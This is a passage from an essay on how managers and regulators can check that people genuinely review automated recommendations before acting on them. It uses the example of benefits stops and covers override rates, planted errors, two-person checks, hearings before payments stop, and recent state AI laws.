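| Planted errors | She catches wrong recommendations that her manager inserted | The errors may be too obvious, or she may learn to recognise them |

Very short review times are more informative than long ones. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months after a computer program flagged them, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Nobody can read a medical file that fast. Ten minutes spent in the claimant's file would show only that the officer had time to read it.

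The system can also affect what she saw. Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) explains that a tool may count as influencing a decision if it filters the information the decider considers. A manager who interviews ten candidates carefully has assessed them, but he has no control over the rejection of the 300 the software never showed him.

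Override rates are easy to misread in both directions. Suppose the benefits system is right 98% of the time and its mistakes are scattered at random. The chance that a batch of 60 files contains no mistakes is

0.98⁶⁰ ≈ 0.30

so a perfect officer would approve everything on about three days in ten. Over 300 files the chance falls to about 0.2%. A week without a refusal would therefore be strong evidence against her, provided the manager knows how often the system is wrong. If he has guessed 98% and the true figure is 99.9%, a perfect officer would still approve all 300 files about three times in four.

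A plausible override rate may also fail to show control. If 60 of 3,000 recommendations are wrong, a perfect officer would refuse those 60. An officer who refused 2% of files at random would also refuse about 60, but only one or two of those recommendations would be wrong. Arbitrary refusals may become more common if managers reward refusals or the company needs some as evidence for a regulator. Someone therefore has to check which recommendations the officer refused.

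Planted errors solve part of this problem because the manager already knows the right answer. Airports similarly insert images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. But a few planted errors give only a rough estimate of an officer's detection rate. An officer who catches nine out of ten may have a true rate anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. If she misses all ten, her true rate is probably below about 31%. The result also applies only to the kind of error the manager planted, so an officer who always notices mismatched names could still miss every hospital note.

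Like the altered-file test, planted errors and override rates can't show whether the officer read the claimant's own file, so her manager also needs logs or records from the Monday. An especially useful record would be a provisional decision that the officer entered before the recommendation appeared. Her manager could compare that decision, made without the advice, with her final one. Most offices would have to redesign their screens to collect it.

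### Making a check a condition of execution

Some writers want decisions held until somebody has checked them. *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (Seck, 2026) distinguishes systems whose outputs people *can* override from systems that can't act without human judgement. It proposes a design in which a language model works through a case in separate steps, such as gathering evidence and checking rules. The program records each step as it happens, then decides whether to complete the case or hold it for a person.

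Seck tested the design on 11 appeals against an insurer's refusal to authorise treatment. It got 91% right, compared with 55% and 45% for two simpler designs. He describes two mistakes by his system, although 91% of 11 cases means only one. He reports that it held its mistakes for review. The simpler designs made five or six mistakes each without alerting anyone. Eleven cases chosen by the system's designer can't show much about how it would perform elsewhere. A system could also avoid unnoticed mistakes by holding every case, so its value also depends on how many correct decisions it holds.

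The benefits office already had a check of this sort. No payment stopped until the officer approved stopping it, but on the careless Monday she approved without looking. A log that a program keeps as it runs can't correct this, and if a language model writes the steps, they may not be what produced its answer. To improve control, the office would have to require something that is hard to do without examining the case. It could ask the officer for a provisional decision before showing her the recommendation, or ask her to state the strongest fact in the claimant's favour.

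It could also require a second person to check the decision. Under Article 14 of the AI Act, organisations that use AI to identify people remotely, for example by their faces, generally may not act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. This helps most if the second person doesn't know what the first decided, because otherwise each may rely on the other to have checked.

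The office could also warn the claimant before his payment stops, so that he can do some of the checking. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that officials must offer welfare recipients a hearing before ending their payments, because someone who has lost them by mistake may have nothing to live on while he appeals. With a week's notice, the claimant could have sent his payslips or explained that he was in hospital when the letters came. His reply would also have given the officer a reason to open the file.

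An obvious objection is that checks take time and money. If a proper review takes ten minutes, 60 files take ten hours, so the office must hire more officers or hold fewer files. The Supreme Court accepted this kind of argument in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), which let officials stop disability benefits without a prior hearing. The Court weighed the person's potential loss, the risk of error under the existing procedure and how much another safeguard would reduce it, and the burden on the government. It thought that disability payments, unlike welfare, did not depend on financial need, and that medical evidence was less likely to mislead officials than the evidence in welfare cases. Even if one disagrees with the result, the method seems right for deciding which files to hold.

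Businesses have made similar complaints about the new state laws. The US Chamber of Commerce wrote that Colorado had published no estimate of what its rules would cost, and asked for at least twelve months to comply (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). California's governor vetoed an earlier, broader bill in 2025, objecting that it imposed "unfocused notification requirements" even on businesses using harmless tools (Elletson, 2025, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*).

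These objections support limiting the rules to decisions that can do serious harm. CCIA (2026), a technology trade group, asked Colorado to presume that general-purpose AI tools fall outside the law if a person "retains full decision authority". This proposal is less convincing, because even the careless officer retained full authority over all sixty stops.

Delay can also hurt the people a check should protect. A bank that waits a week before blocking a stolen card has lost the money. If the office is deciding whether to *start* a payment, an applicant with no income may prefer a quick automated approval to a careful review next month. The office could pay eligible applicants at once and hold only refusals and stops. Continuing a payment by mistake would cost the office some money, part of which it might recover, but a mistaken stop could make the claimant miss his rent.

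A check beforehand doesn't remove the need for an explanation afterwards, because careful officers also make mistakes. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court of Justice treated the explanation as something a person needs to challenge the decision. The claimant can't correct the employer's figures until he knows that the office relied on them. An explanation can help him even if it poorly describes what the officer thought. If she writes that he didn't answer letters, he can send proof that he was in hospital, and the office can reconsider the stop whether or not the unanswered letters had influenced her.

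Later explanations are most useful when people act on them. The families suing UnitedHealth allege that few patients appealed. If they are right, successful appeals corrected at most a small share of any mistakes. An office could correct more by checking similar files when an appeal reveals a mistake. If the claimant proves that the system ignored his hospital note, the office can search for other people in hospital whose payments it stopped, including those who never complained.
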